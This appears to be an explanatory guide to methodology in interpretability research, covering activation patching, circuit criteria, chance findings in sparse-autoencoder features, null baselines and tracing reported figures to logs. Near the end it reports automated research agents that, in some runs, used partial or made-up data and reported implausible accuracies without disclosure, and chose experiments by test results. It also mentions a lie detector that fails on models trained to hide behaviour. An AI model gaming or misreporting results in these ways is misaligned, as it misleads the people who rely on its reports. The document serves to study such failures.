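| Madrid, with head B from Denver | 3.5 | 7.0 | −3.5 | −25% |

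For head A, the calculation is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6. Head B pushes the model away from the right answer, as real heads sometimes do.

### How the set-up changes the result

The same patches can give quite different results under another measure. Suppose the model chooses only between the two words. The probability of "Fahrenheit" is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run, 73% with head A patched and 3% with head B patched. Measured by probability, head A restores 71% of the gap instead of 50%, and head B's effect shrinks from −25% to −10%. Head B looks less harmful because the probability was already low and can't fall below zero.

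Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already mapped a circuit for this task, in which two heads lower the correct name's score. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they measured effects by probability, a harmful head had to lower the correct name's probability by at least 0.027, but that probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, while both were detected when effects were measured by logit difference.

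Another reason they recommend the logit difference is that the subtraction cancels out the effect of a head that raises the scores of all names equally. Such a head doesn't favor either John or Mary, but it still changes the probability of each name.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching can trace only what differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

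Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode a word, instead of swapping the word for another. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise made the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL stand out two to five times as much as word swaps did. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise gives the model input unlike anything in its training. In ordinary sentences, the name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name, but under noise they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are false.

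Researchers can also work in the other direction, by replacing a component's activation in the clean run and seeing how much of the behaviour disappears. They then have to choose a replacement value. Suppose head A adds 5 to the logit difference on Denver prompts and 2 on Madrid prompts, and the other components' contributions stay fixed:

| Replacement for head A in the Denver run | LD | Answer |
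|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | Fahrenheit |
| Its average over both kinds of prompt | 2.5 | Fahrenheit |
| Its value on the Madrid prompt | 1.0 | Fahrenheit |
| Zero | −1.0 | Celsius |

Only replacing head A's output with zero flips the answer, because this also removes the 2 that head A adds regardless of which city the user names. A team that used zero could report that head A is essential, while a team that used the average could report that it is unnecessary. Both reports would be honest, but a reader needs to know the replacement value to interpret either one.

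Researchers also choose whether to patch one layer or several at once. In GPT-2 XL, the highest effect from patching 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together was 40% to 75% larger than the highest sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current models, but the arithmetic behind the missed head applies to models of any size.

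### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching produces a list of candidate components. Researchers usually use three criteria to judge whether those components make a good circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model on Denver prompts, and let F(C) be the same average when only the circuit works normally and every other component has a replacement value.

| Criterion | Question | Measure | Better result |
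|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone behave like the model? | Gap between F(M) and F(C) | Lower |
| Completeness | Do they still behave alike after both lose the same components, K? | Gap between F(M without K) and F(C without K) | Lower |
| Minimality | Does each component k matter? | Gap between F(C) and F(C without k) | Higher |

Suppose the five heads alone give 3.8 and the whole model gives 4.0. The gap is only 0.2, so the circuit is quite faithful. The team then removes head D from both. The whole model drops only to 3.6, but the circuit drops to 1.0. The circuit is therefore incomplete, because some component outside it must compensate when head D is missing.

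A careful test of minimality removes each head on its own and again after removing some of the others, because two heads may do the same job and the circuit may fail only when both are removed. Removing head E alone could therefore leave the circuit at 3.8 even if E contributes to the answer.

A "circuit" that contains the entire model would be perfectly faithful and complete, so a report has to give the circuit's size. It also has to state which scores are better. Some papers express faithfulness as a ratio, here 3.8 / 4.0 or 95%, where the best value is 100% and 130% is no improvement on it. Lan and colleagues write minimality as F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every component k, and describe F only as a metric that compares the circuit's behaviour with the model's. The inequality makes sense if F measures disagreement, because removing a needed component should increase it. If F measures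 similarity, the inequality would have to be reversed.

### When several circuits fit equally well

A circuit can do well on these criteria and still not be the only one that does. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one set of parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which explanations of neural networks failed this test at every stage:

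- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, meaning that swapping internal values always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.
- One such algorithm matched several different parts of the activation space equally well.

Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These are different procedures with identical outputs, and a network with more parts than it needs could contain both.

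Zero error therefore supports the claim "this circuit can reproduce the behaviour", but not "this is *the* circuit". To support the stronger claim, a team would have to describe how it searched for other circuits and why it ruled them out.

### The dispute over group operations

In one well-known case, two research teams explained the same kind of network differently. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the network had to predict the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. It had only one hidden layer, and researchers could test it on every possible input, 14,400 in total, which nobody can do with a language model.

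Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. In their main network, two patterns predicted by this theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Deleting the main matrix product from the hidden neurons raised the network's error (its loss) from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Deleting everything else did not raise the loss.

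That is strong evidence that the output depends on the product, but weaker evidence about how the network computes the product. The product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that supposedly calculated it, and the team did not fully explain how those neurons perform the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks with the same set-up and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 first. Each neuron helps rule out some possible answers, and together they leave only one. When the team removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each "matrix" is a single number. They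 also showed that cosets would produce the same patterns in the output scores, so those patterns don't favour the matrix theory over the coset explanation.

To test their own theory, Stander and colleagues changed the networks in ways that should either break a coset mechanism or leave it intact, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53, which works like a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, that task has no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using them. The average accuracies were:

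| Change | Rearrangements (Stander) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' activation function with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have shown that the coset theory was wrong, but passing them was weak evidence that it was right.

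Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two theories. The matrices move a small fixed set of vectors among themselves, for example five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that measures one of these vectors gives the same value for every rearrangement that moves that vector to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The new explanation also answers an older question, why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a full circuit, and the other needs 100.

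They tested this by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count an input as proven correct if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the idealized network scores the correct answer at least 5 points above any other, and the real network's differences from it can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should make such a proof faster than trying every input, and this proof took 0.75 seconds on average instead of 2.20. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, while a proof based on the coset theory guaranteed 0% for every network.

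That 0% doesn't refute the coset theory, because Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions about everything they left unexplained. They also claim to understand only about half of the networks. Many of the other networks departed from their account in identifiable ways, which the team discovered because the proofs failed.

Lan and colleagues attribute the original conflict to methodological inconsistencies, but Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier set-up, and both teams published their code. Other disclosures would have exposed the difference sooner:

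- What the explanation leaves out. The matrix theory treated the neurons' non-linear step as a black box. The coset theory didn't mention a constant that the network adds to each output score, and Wu and colleagues found that this constant was large.
- What rival theories predict for each test. A table would have shown that many results fitted both.
- Results from a network that can't use the proposed mechanism, such as the one for addition modulo 53.
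- The number of networks in which the whole mechanism holds. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had the neuron properties that the earlier teams described, but only 55 showed no departure from the full explanation.

### Identification assumptions

Lin and Liu want papers to disclose such gaps before anyone finds a rival explanation. They borrow the idea of an identification assumption from economics, where it means a condition that must hold for a measured result to support a causal claim. For example, the finding that people who take vitamins live longer supports a causal claim about vitamins only if those people don't differ from others in some other way that affects how long they live.

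In the thermometer example, patching supports the claim about the five heads only on these assumptions:

- The five heads cover every route by which the city affects the unit.
- The patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally idle.
- The logit difference captures the behaviour that the team wants to explain.

Claims about sparse autoencoders rest on different assumptions. One is that the features are the model's own basic units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. This finding weakens the case for calling either set of features the model's own.

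Lin and Liu coded ten well-known interpretability papers on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 explicitly causal without naming a basis, 8 implicitly causal |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with a partial discussion, 4 with none |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 with a full test, 3 with a partial one, 7 with none |
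| A validation measure used in place of stated assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

A validation measure, such as faithfulness or the size of a patching effect, records what happened in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the only one that could have produced that result. The two papers in the last row that made this distinction were both mainly about the failures of existing methods.

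None of the ten papers has a dedicated section, which is less of a failing than it sounds because the field has never had a convention of writing one. The counts also can't show how common the problem is, because the sample is small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of at random, and a single person coded them.

Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, but only from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. The coders couldn't tell from an abstract whether the paper had a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 had one adds very little. The coders also disagreed a lot, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a validation measure in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

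Lin and Liu's main argument doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or stress them, and explain what would follow if they failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste the same paragraph into every paper, and they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions have any substance, though that kind of review is hard to get.

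### Is usefulness evidence enough?

Some people see interpretability as engineering rather than a science of causes. On this view, if strengthening the American signal reliably makes the model answer in Fahrenheit, a company that wants Fahrenheit can use the method without knowing why it works, as doctors did with aspirin for decades. A tool that works on new data has also passed a test that a useless tool would usually fail. That can be more convincing than a neat story about a circuit, which may fit every result already collected and still be false.

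Lin and Liu reply that their requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, so researchers who describe what their tool does without claiming to know how the model works are exempt. This seems fair, but it also means that a tool's usefulness is evidence for a weaker claim. Changing the unit shows that the signal *can* affect the answer, but something else in the model may normally determine the unit.

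The difference between having a working tool and having found a mechanism matters when conditions change. Cooney and colleagues' activation-based lie detector did well on prompted lies but barely better than chance on the lies of models trained to hide a behaviour. Its success on prompted lies was not evidence that it had found whatever makes a statement a lie inside the model. A team that claims only to have a working tool can report the tool's error rates and test conditions without using the word "mechanism".

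## Could an interpretability result be due to chance or selection?

If researchers search enough features, some will look linked to almost any behaviour by chance. Suppose a team looking for a feature that is active when a model flatters its user tests 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder on 100 replies, half of them flattering. Even if none of the features has a real link to flattery, about 10 will pass a test at the 0.001 level (10,000 × 0.001).

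If researchers compare 10,000 features with the labels on 100 replies, the best match will look impressive even if it is due to chance. If each feature has a one-half probability of being active on each reply, regardless of its label, a feature will match 50 labels on average, but the best of the 10,000 will typically match 69. A single feature chosen in advance would match that many less than once in 10,000 tries.

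Most searches vary more than the feature being tested. For example, testing 10,000 features in each of five layers with two prompt wordings takes 100,000 tests and produces about 100 false discoveries. Steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a feature's direction to change its output, also requires choosing how strong the push should be. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried 20 strengths for every feature they tested.

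### Choosing on one set and confirming on another

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 features and an overall level of 0.05, each feature has to be significant at 0.000005. This limits false discoveries, but it can also miss weak real links. It also doesn't correct the inflated score of the top feature, which the team would still report as 69%.

A fresh set of replies solves both problems:

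1. Score all 10,000 features on the first 100 replies.
2. Keep the best ten, and write down what will count as confirmation.
3. Test only those ten on 100 new replies, at a level of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005.

If none of the ten features has a real link to the labels, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. The feature that matched 69 labels by luck should match about 50 of the new ones, while a feature with a real link keeps its true accuracy. As with thresholds, using separate data prevents a lucky choice from inflating the reported figure.

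The new replies should also differ in kind from the old ones, because confirming a result on new data rules out luck but not a confound that both sets share. For example, if every flattering reply in both sets has more exclamation marks than the neutral replies, a feature that detects exclamation marks will pass both tests.

Choosing examples is another form of selection. Papers often illustrate a feature with the texts on which it is most active. A feature that looks like "flattery" in its 15 strongest examples may also be weakly active on thousands of unrelated texts. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting negative cases.

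An unreported choice of examples can change a result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reran a project in which an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit. They got 0.72 and found that the agent had used only a subset of the examples. This subset made the circuit look worse, but another could just as easily have made it look better.

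Forgotten attempts are the hardest part of a search to count. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay by one of the creators of a steering benchmark, describes how researchers expect a certain result, adjust the set-up when it doesn't appear and try again. It calls this an informal kind of supervised learning. A team can't list every idea it abandoned, but it can count the configurations it ran. It can also confirm the result on new data, which works even if the count is wrong.

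### Null baselines

A null baseline runs the same method where the claimed structure should be absent. If the result is just as good there, it can't be evidence for that structure. The usual versions are:

| Null baseline | What the researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Run the method on an untrained copy of the network | Whether the result depends on anything the network learned |
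| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels at random and repeat the whole search | How good the best candidate looks by luck |
| Random directions | Push the activations equally far in random directions | Whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Control task | Train the same probe to predict arbitrary labels | How much the probe can memorize |

These checks go back to Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a map looks the same after the network's weights are randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Lan and colleagues and later work on sparse autoencoders both cite the 2018 paper for these checks.

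A shuffling test has to repeat the entire search, including the choice of the best feature. In the flattery example, suppose the best feature matches 72 of the 100 labels. Testing only that feature against shuffled labels would make 72 matches look almost impossible by chance. But if the team shuffles the labels and searches all 10,000 features again, the best one will match at least 72 about 6% of the time. Unlike dividing the significance level, this method also accounts for features that resemble each other.

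If the team tries 20 strengths for its chosen feature and reports the best, it should do the same for each random direction. A random direction can still be too easy to beat, because a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random one may hardly affect anything the model uses. The directions of other, unrelated features make a stricter comparison.

For a control task, the researchers might give every word an arbitrary label, such as A for "cat" and B for "Tuesday", and keep it the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels. If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy but also predicts the arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy, it may be succeeding mostly by memorizing words. If it scores 55% on the control task, the 97% is much better evidence that the model represented the difference between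 nouns and verbs in a usable form.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- The trained model.
- The model as it was before training.
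- A copy with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same kind of copy, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that encode each token on input and output.
- The trained model with random noise in place of every input token, as a control in which no explanation should work.

They trained autoencoders on each version, usually with 100 million tokens of text, and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The same model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

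In smaller models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. On the largest model, the trained and random versions' scores overlapped, while the control was near chance. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also found that the features of random and trained networks differed in how many different tokens activated them. In the random networks, features at every layer responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and included one for phrases about economic development.

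The scores can match anyway because simple features score highly, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. An explanation such as "Active on the word 'papers'" is very easy to write and check. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 test of a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers found many single-token features too but couldn't make much sense of the others. To separate trained networks from random ones, the interpretability score would have to reward complexity as well as accuracy.

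### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the features' directions. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions: one kept its random decoder directions, one kept its random encoder weights, and a "soft-frozen" one had to keep its decoder directions close to their starting values.

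In their summary, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on interpretability and the restricted ones scored 0.87. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing, which changes one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because the closest matches in interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Its directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be learned (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). With the decoder completely frozen, the causal editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

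The chance level also affects how to interpret the gap between two scores. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so the ordinary autoencoder's 0.72 is 0.22 above chance and the restricted version's 0.69 is 0.19 above chance. The restricted version therefore loses about 14% of the ordinary autoencoder's advantage over guessing, although its raw score is only about 4% lower.

The probing results are still a problem for the usual interpretation. The test picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. In one comparison, the completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because some of its 73,728 features will align with a concept by chance.

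They also used artificial data with known features to test whether autoencoders find structure that is there. This differs from a null baseline, which can show that a score is too easy to achieve. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, some used much more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

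Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed offers a further check, since a feature that belongs to the model should reappear. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between training runs with the similarity between random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, the autoencoders could seem fully trained by their reconstruction error even though their features matched across runs hardly better than random ones did (within 1.5%).

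*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that even when individual features don't reappear, as a group they can still span a region of activation space that does. A claim about that region may then hold up even if a claim about a single feature, such as "feature 3121", doesn't.

### Do features beat simpler methods?

Beating a null baseline shows that a method does something, but a simpler method might do it better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from others. It compared probes trained on autoencoder features with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations.

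The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data, to avoid selecting on the test data. They did this first with only the ordinary methods available, and then with the autoencoder probes added.

With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower when these probes were among the candidates. Adding them also didn't meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some training labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

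The comparison involved some selection. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the ordinary methods did best, which may have favoured those methods. But they also narrowed down the autoencoders by their average test scores, which favoured the autoencoders.

A search for features that distinguish two classes can pick up irrelevant ones. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features that differed most between the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. When the team kept only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant, AUROC on altered texts rose by 0.024.

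*AxBench* (2025) claims in its title that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering. In what they call a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches among features that seemed likely to affect the output. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as asking the model to mention the topic.

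Their selection was mostly sound. They tuned the method by hand on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four forums out of the tuning. They chose each feature's steering strength on some responses and scored it on others. *AxBench* had used one strength for all features, so part of the improvement may come from giving each feature its own strength.

The two results also come from different kinds of samples. Jørgensen and Hansen report on 50 matches chosen for quality, while their reproduction of the earlier baseline uses 100 features sampled at random. A company that needs one good baseball feature cares about the best matches, but someone relying on the published label of an arbitrary feature needs to know the average result.

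### How much circuits vary

A search for a circuit also selects from many candidates, usually the connections, or edges, between a model's components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey, and measure how much it changes with the data. Their main tool is the bootstrap:

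1. Draw prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old one.
2. Search for the circuit again with the new set.
3. Repeat this 100 times and compare the circuits.

They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model. These are averages over three small language models and up to three simple language tasks:

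| What changed | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one set | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sets of prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Same prompts, reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows aren't fully comparable because the team didn't reword the prompts for one of the tasks.

Much of the variation seems to come from edges near the cut-off. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Its standard deviation was about half its mean when the team measured the effect exactly by patching, and often more than its mean with a popular fast approximation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the error to a tenth of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify a strong edge, but an edge just above the cut-off can easily fall below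 it in the next sample.

The settings of the search mattered more than the data. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that had only three edges in common. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, and the maximum for circuits of those sizes is 0.36. Their errors were almost the same, 19% and 20%, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

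On the other two tasks, every circuit for this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. The instability there shows that the method failed to find a good circuit, not that a good circuit keeps changing. The study also tests only one family of search methods. It counts every edge equally, so the circuits could share a stable core while minor edges change.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a mean index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable, and they stress that this number is tentative. Reporting the index is useful whatever the minimum. A team can also list how often each edge appeared, to show whether the circuit has a stable core.

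### What a failed null test refutes

When a method scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score can't support a claim about what the trained network learned, though the claim may still be true. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say that their results are about evaluation methods and don't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing meaningful.

The random network may also contain some of the structure being studied. It gives the same word the same starting vector every time, so a feature for the word "papers" correctly describes something in it. Finding that feature in the random network refutes the claim that it is a product of training, but not the claim that it is active on the word "papers". Before running a null baseline, researchers therefore need to state what they expect to disappear in the random network.

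An average over features also doesn't show whether any one feature is meaningful. If only the trained network has a feature for economic development that works on new text, that feature is still interesting even when the average scores of trained and random networks match. Passing a null test rules out only the explanation that the baseline represents, so a probe that beats shuffled labels may still be detecting exclamation marks rather than the intended concept.

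### What to report about the search

A report should give the number of candidates, the selection rule, the result on new data with an interval, the result for the null baselines, and the cases where the explanation failed. An invented report on the flattery feature could do this in a paragraph:

> We searched 50,000 features (10,000 in each of layers 8 to 12) on 200 flattering and 200 neutral replies, and kept the ten with the highest AUROC. On 400 new replies about other subjects, three of the ten were significant at the 0.005 level. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.79 in the search and 0.74 on the new replies (95% interval 0.69 to 0.79). In 1,000 searches with shuffled labels, the highest AUROC was 0.67. The same search on an untrained copy of the model gave a best AUROC of 0.58 on the new replies. The trained model's best feature was usually inactive on sarcastic flattery and often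 active on wedding speeches. The examples we print are a random sample of the replies that activated it.

The failures suggest that the feature may represent warm praise in general rather than flattery. A team that hasn't run these checks can still publish an interesting feature, as long as it calls the finding exploratory and says how many features it looked at.

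## How can a reader trace a figure back to the experiment?

A reader should be able to trace a published number to the script that calculated it, then to the runs whose results the script read, and then to each run's raw outputs, settings, code and data. If one of these links is missing, the reader has to take everything beyond it on trust.

### From a table cell to a run

Suppose a paper reports that Sieve, an invented jailbreak detector, caught 85.0% of 250 attacks. Sieve asks a language model to rate each prompt from 0 to 100 and flags ratings above a threshold. The paper's repository names the script behind each table, and the script for this figure reads one run:

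```
run:        r-0417, 14 August 2026, finished
plan:       version of 3 August
code:       commit 9e1c4d2, no uncommitted changes
model:      otter-2 (release of 3 May 2026), temperature 1.0
data:       suffix-attacks v3, hash c20f81...
threshold:  62, from run r-0398
items:      250 sent, 240 scored, 10 not parsed
outputs:    r-0417.jsonl (ID, raw reply, score, verdict, error)
```

A commit is a saved state of the code with its own identifier. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

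A second researcher could check the 85.0% without running the model:

1. Compare the hash of the data file with the one in the log, to make sure that it is the same file.
2. Count the scores above 62 in the outputs. There are 204.
3. Divide by the 250 attacks. The result is 81.6%, which doesn't match the paper.
4. Divide by the 240 scored attacks instead. The result is 85.0%, so the script left out ten attacks.
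5. Read the ten raw replies. Eight are ratings such as "91/100", which the program couldn't parse, and two are refusals.

If the eight ratings are all above 62, the corrected rate is 212 / 250, or 84.8%. The researcher could discover that the mistake was harmless only because the team had saved the raw replies as well as the scores. She can then open run r-0398 to check that a threshold of 62 flags about 1% of the harmless calibration prompts.

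### Recomputing, rerunning and replicating

There are three ways to check a result, and they catch different errors:

| Check | What the second researcher uses | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Saved outputs and scores | Wrong denominators, arithmetic slips, a threshold other than the stated one | Faults in the code that produced the outputs |
| Rerunning | The same code, data and settings | Missing files, unlisted software, results that someone edited by hand, luck in sampling | Bugs, because the same code repeats them |
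| Replicating | New data and usually new code | Bugs, steps missing from the description, results that hold only for the original data | The reason for a mismatch, because several things changed at once |

Recomputing usually takes only minutes, so every report should at least make it possible. But a result can pass the first two checks and still be wrong. Rerunning the released code for the lie detector discussed earlier would have reproduced its published detection rate, because the threshold discrepancy was in the code.

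Rerunning an experiment also becomes harder with time. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two automated research systems and had to replace the code-writing model in one because its vendor had deprecated it. A reader can still check saved outputs after a model is deprecated.

Bai and colleagues both reran and replicated experiments in their study of interpretability projects. An AI agent first ran the original code. In a fresh session, an agent repeated the experiments from the plan and code without seeing the report, so that it couldn't copy the conclusions. A result had to fall within 5% of the original to count as a match. The agent also tried each finding on a new model and on new data, but this was a weak test because one successful example was enough to pass.

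### What an Inspect log contains

Software can write most of these records automatically. Inspect, an open evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), saves a log for each task it evaluates. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the format, lists fields for nearly every link in the chain:

| Link | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Run | A unique identifier, start and end times, and whether the run succeeded, failed or was cancelled |
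| Results | Each metric, with the numbers of scored and unscored items |
| Items | Input, target answer, raw output, score and errors for each one |
| Settings | Model name, generation settings, limits, and any changes made during the run |
| Code | The commit, a flag for uncommitted changes, and package versions |
| Data | The dataset's name and location, the item IDs, and whether anyone shuffled them |

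Inspect also supports two of the three checks directly. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a guide to the tool, users can recalculate metrics from saved scores, or export a run's settings to a file and use it to rerun the evaluation.

If someone uses Inspect's editing functions to correct a score, for example because the judge had a bug, Inspect keeps the old value and records who changed it, when and why. Users can also edit a log directly and save it over the original, so the history is complete only if they always use these functions.

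If the code had uncommitted changes, Inspect's log flags that the named commit isn't exactly the code that ran, but it doesn't save the changes. The log records the model's name, which may not identify the exact release. To save space, it keeps complete model requests and replies only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the user asks for all of them.

### Failed, excluded and repeated runs

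A log of the published run can't show how many other runs the team tried. Suppose the Sieve repository also contains runs r-0415 and r-0416, which used the same settings and caught 79% and 81% of the scored attacks. The results differ because the model's ratings vary at temperature 1.0. The paper's 85% is the best of the three runs, which average about 82%. If the team had deleted the other two logs, readers couldn't have known about those runs.

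Like unscored items, failed runs matter because the prompts that crash a program may also be the ones on which the detector does worst. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation fails, and a retry creates a new file instead of replacing the old one. Users can also mark items as invalid and give a reason, which is better than deleting them.

Luo and colleagues showed how misleading a paper can be without these records. They gave the two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an artificial task of classifying strings of symbols. They had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no classifier could legitimately score above about 80% or 70%, respectively.

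In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. The researchers suspected that the system might have trained on the test data, but the code showed that in those four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. The finished papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either case.

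The team also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test results all put them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test results and left the others alone. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, before | After | The AI Scientist v2, before | After |
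|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst training and validation results | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

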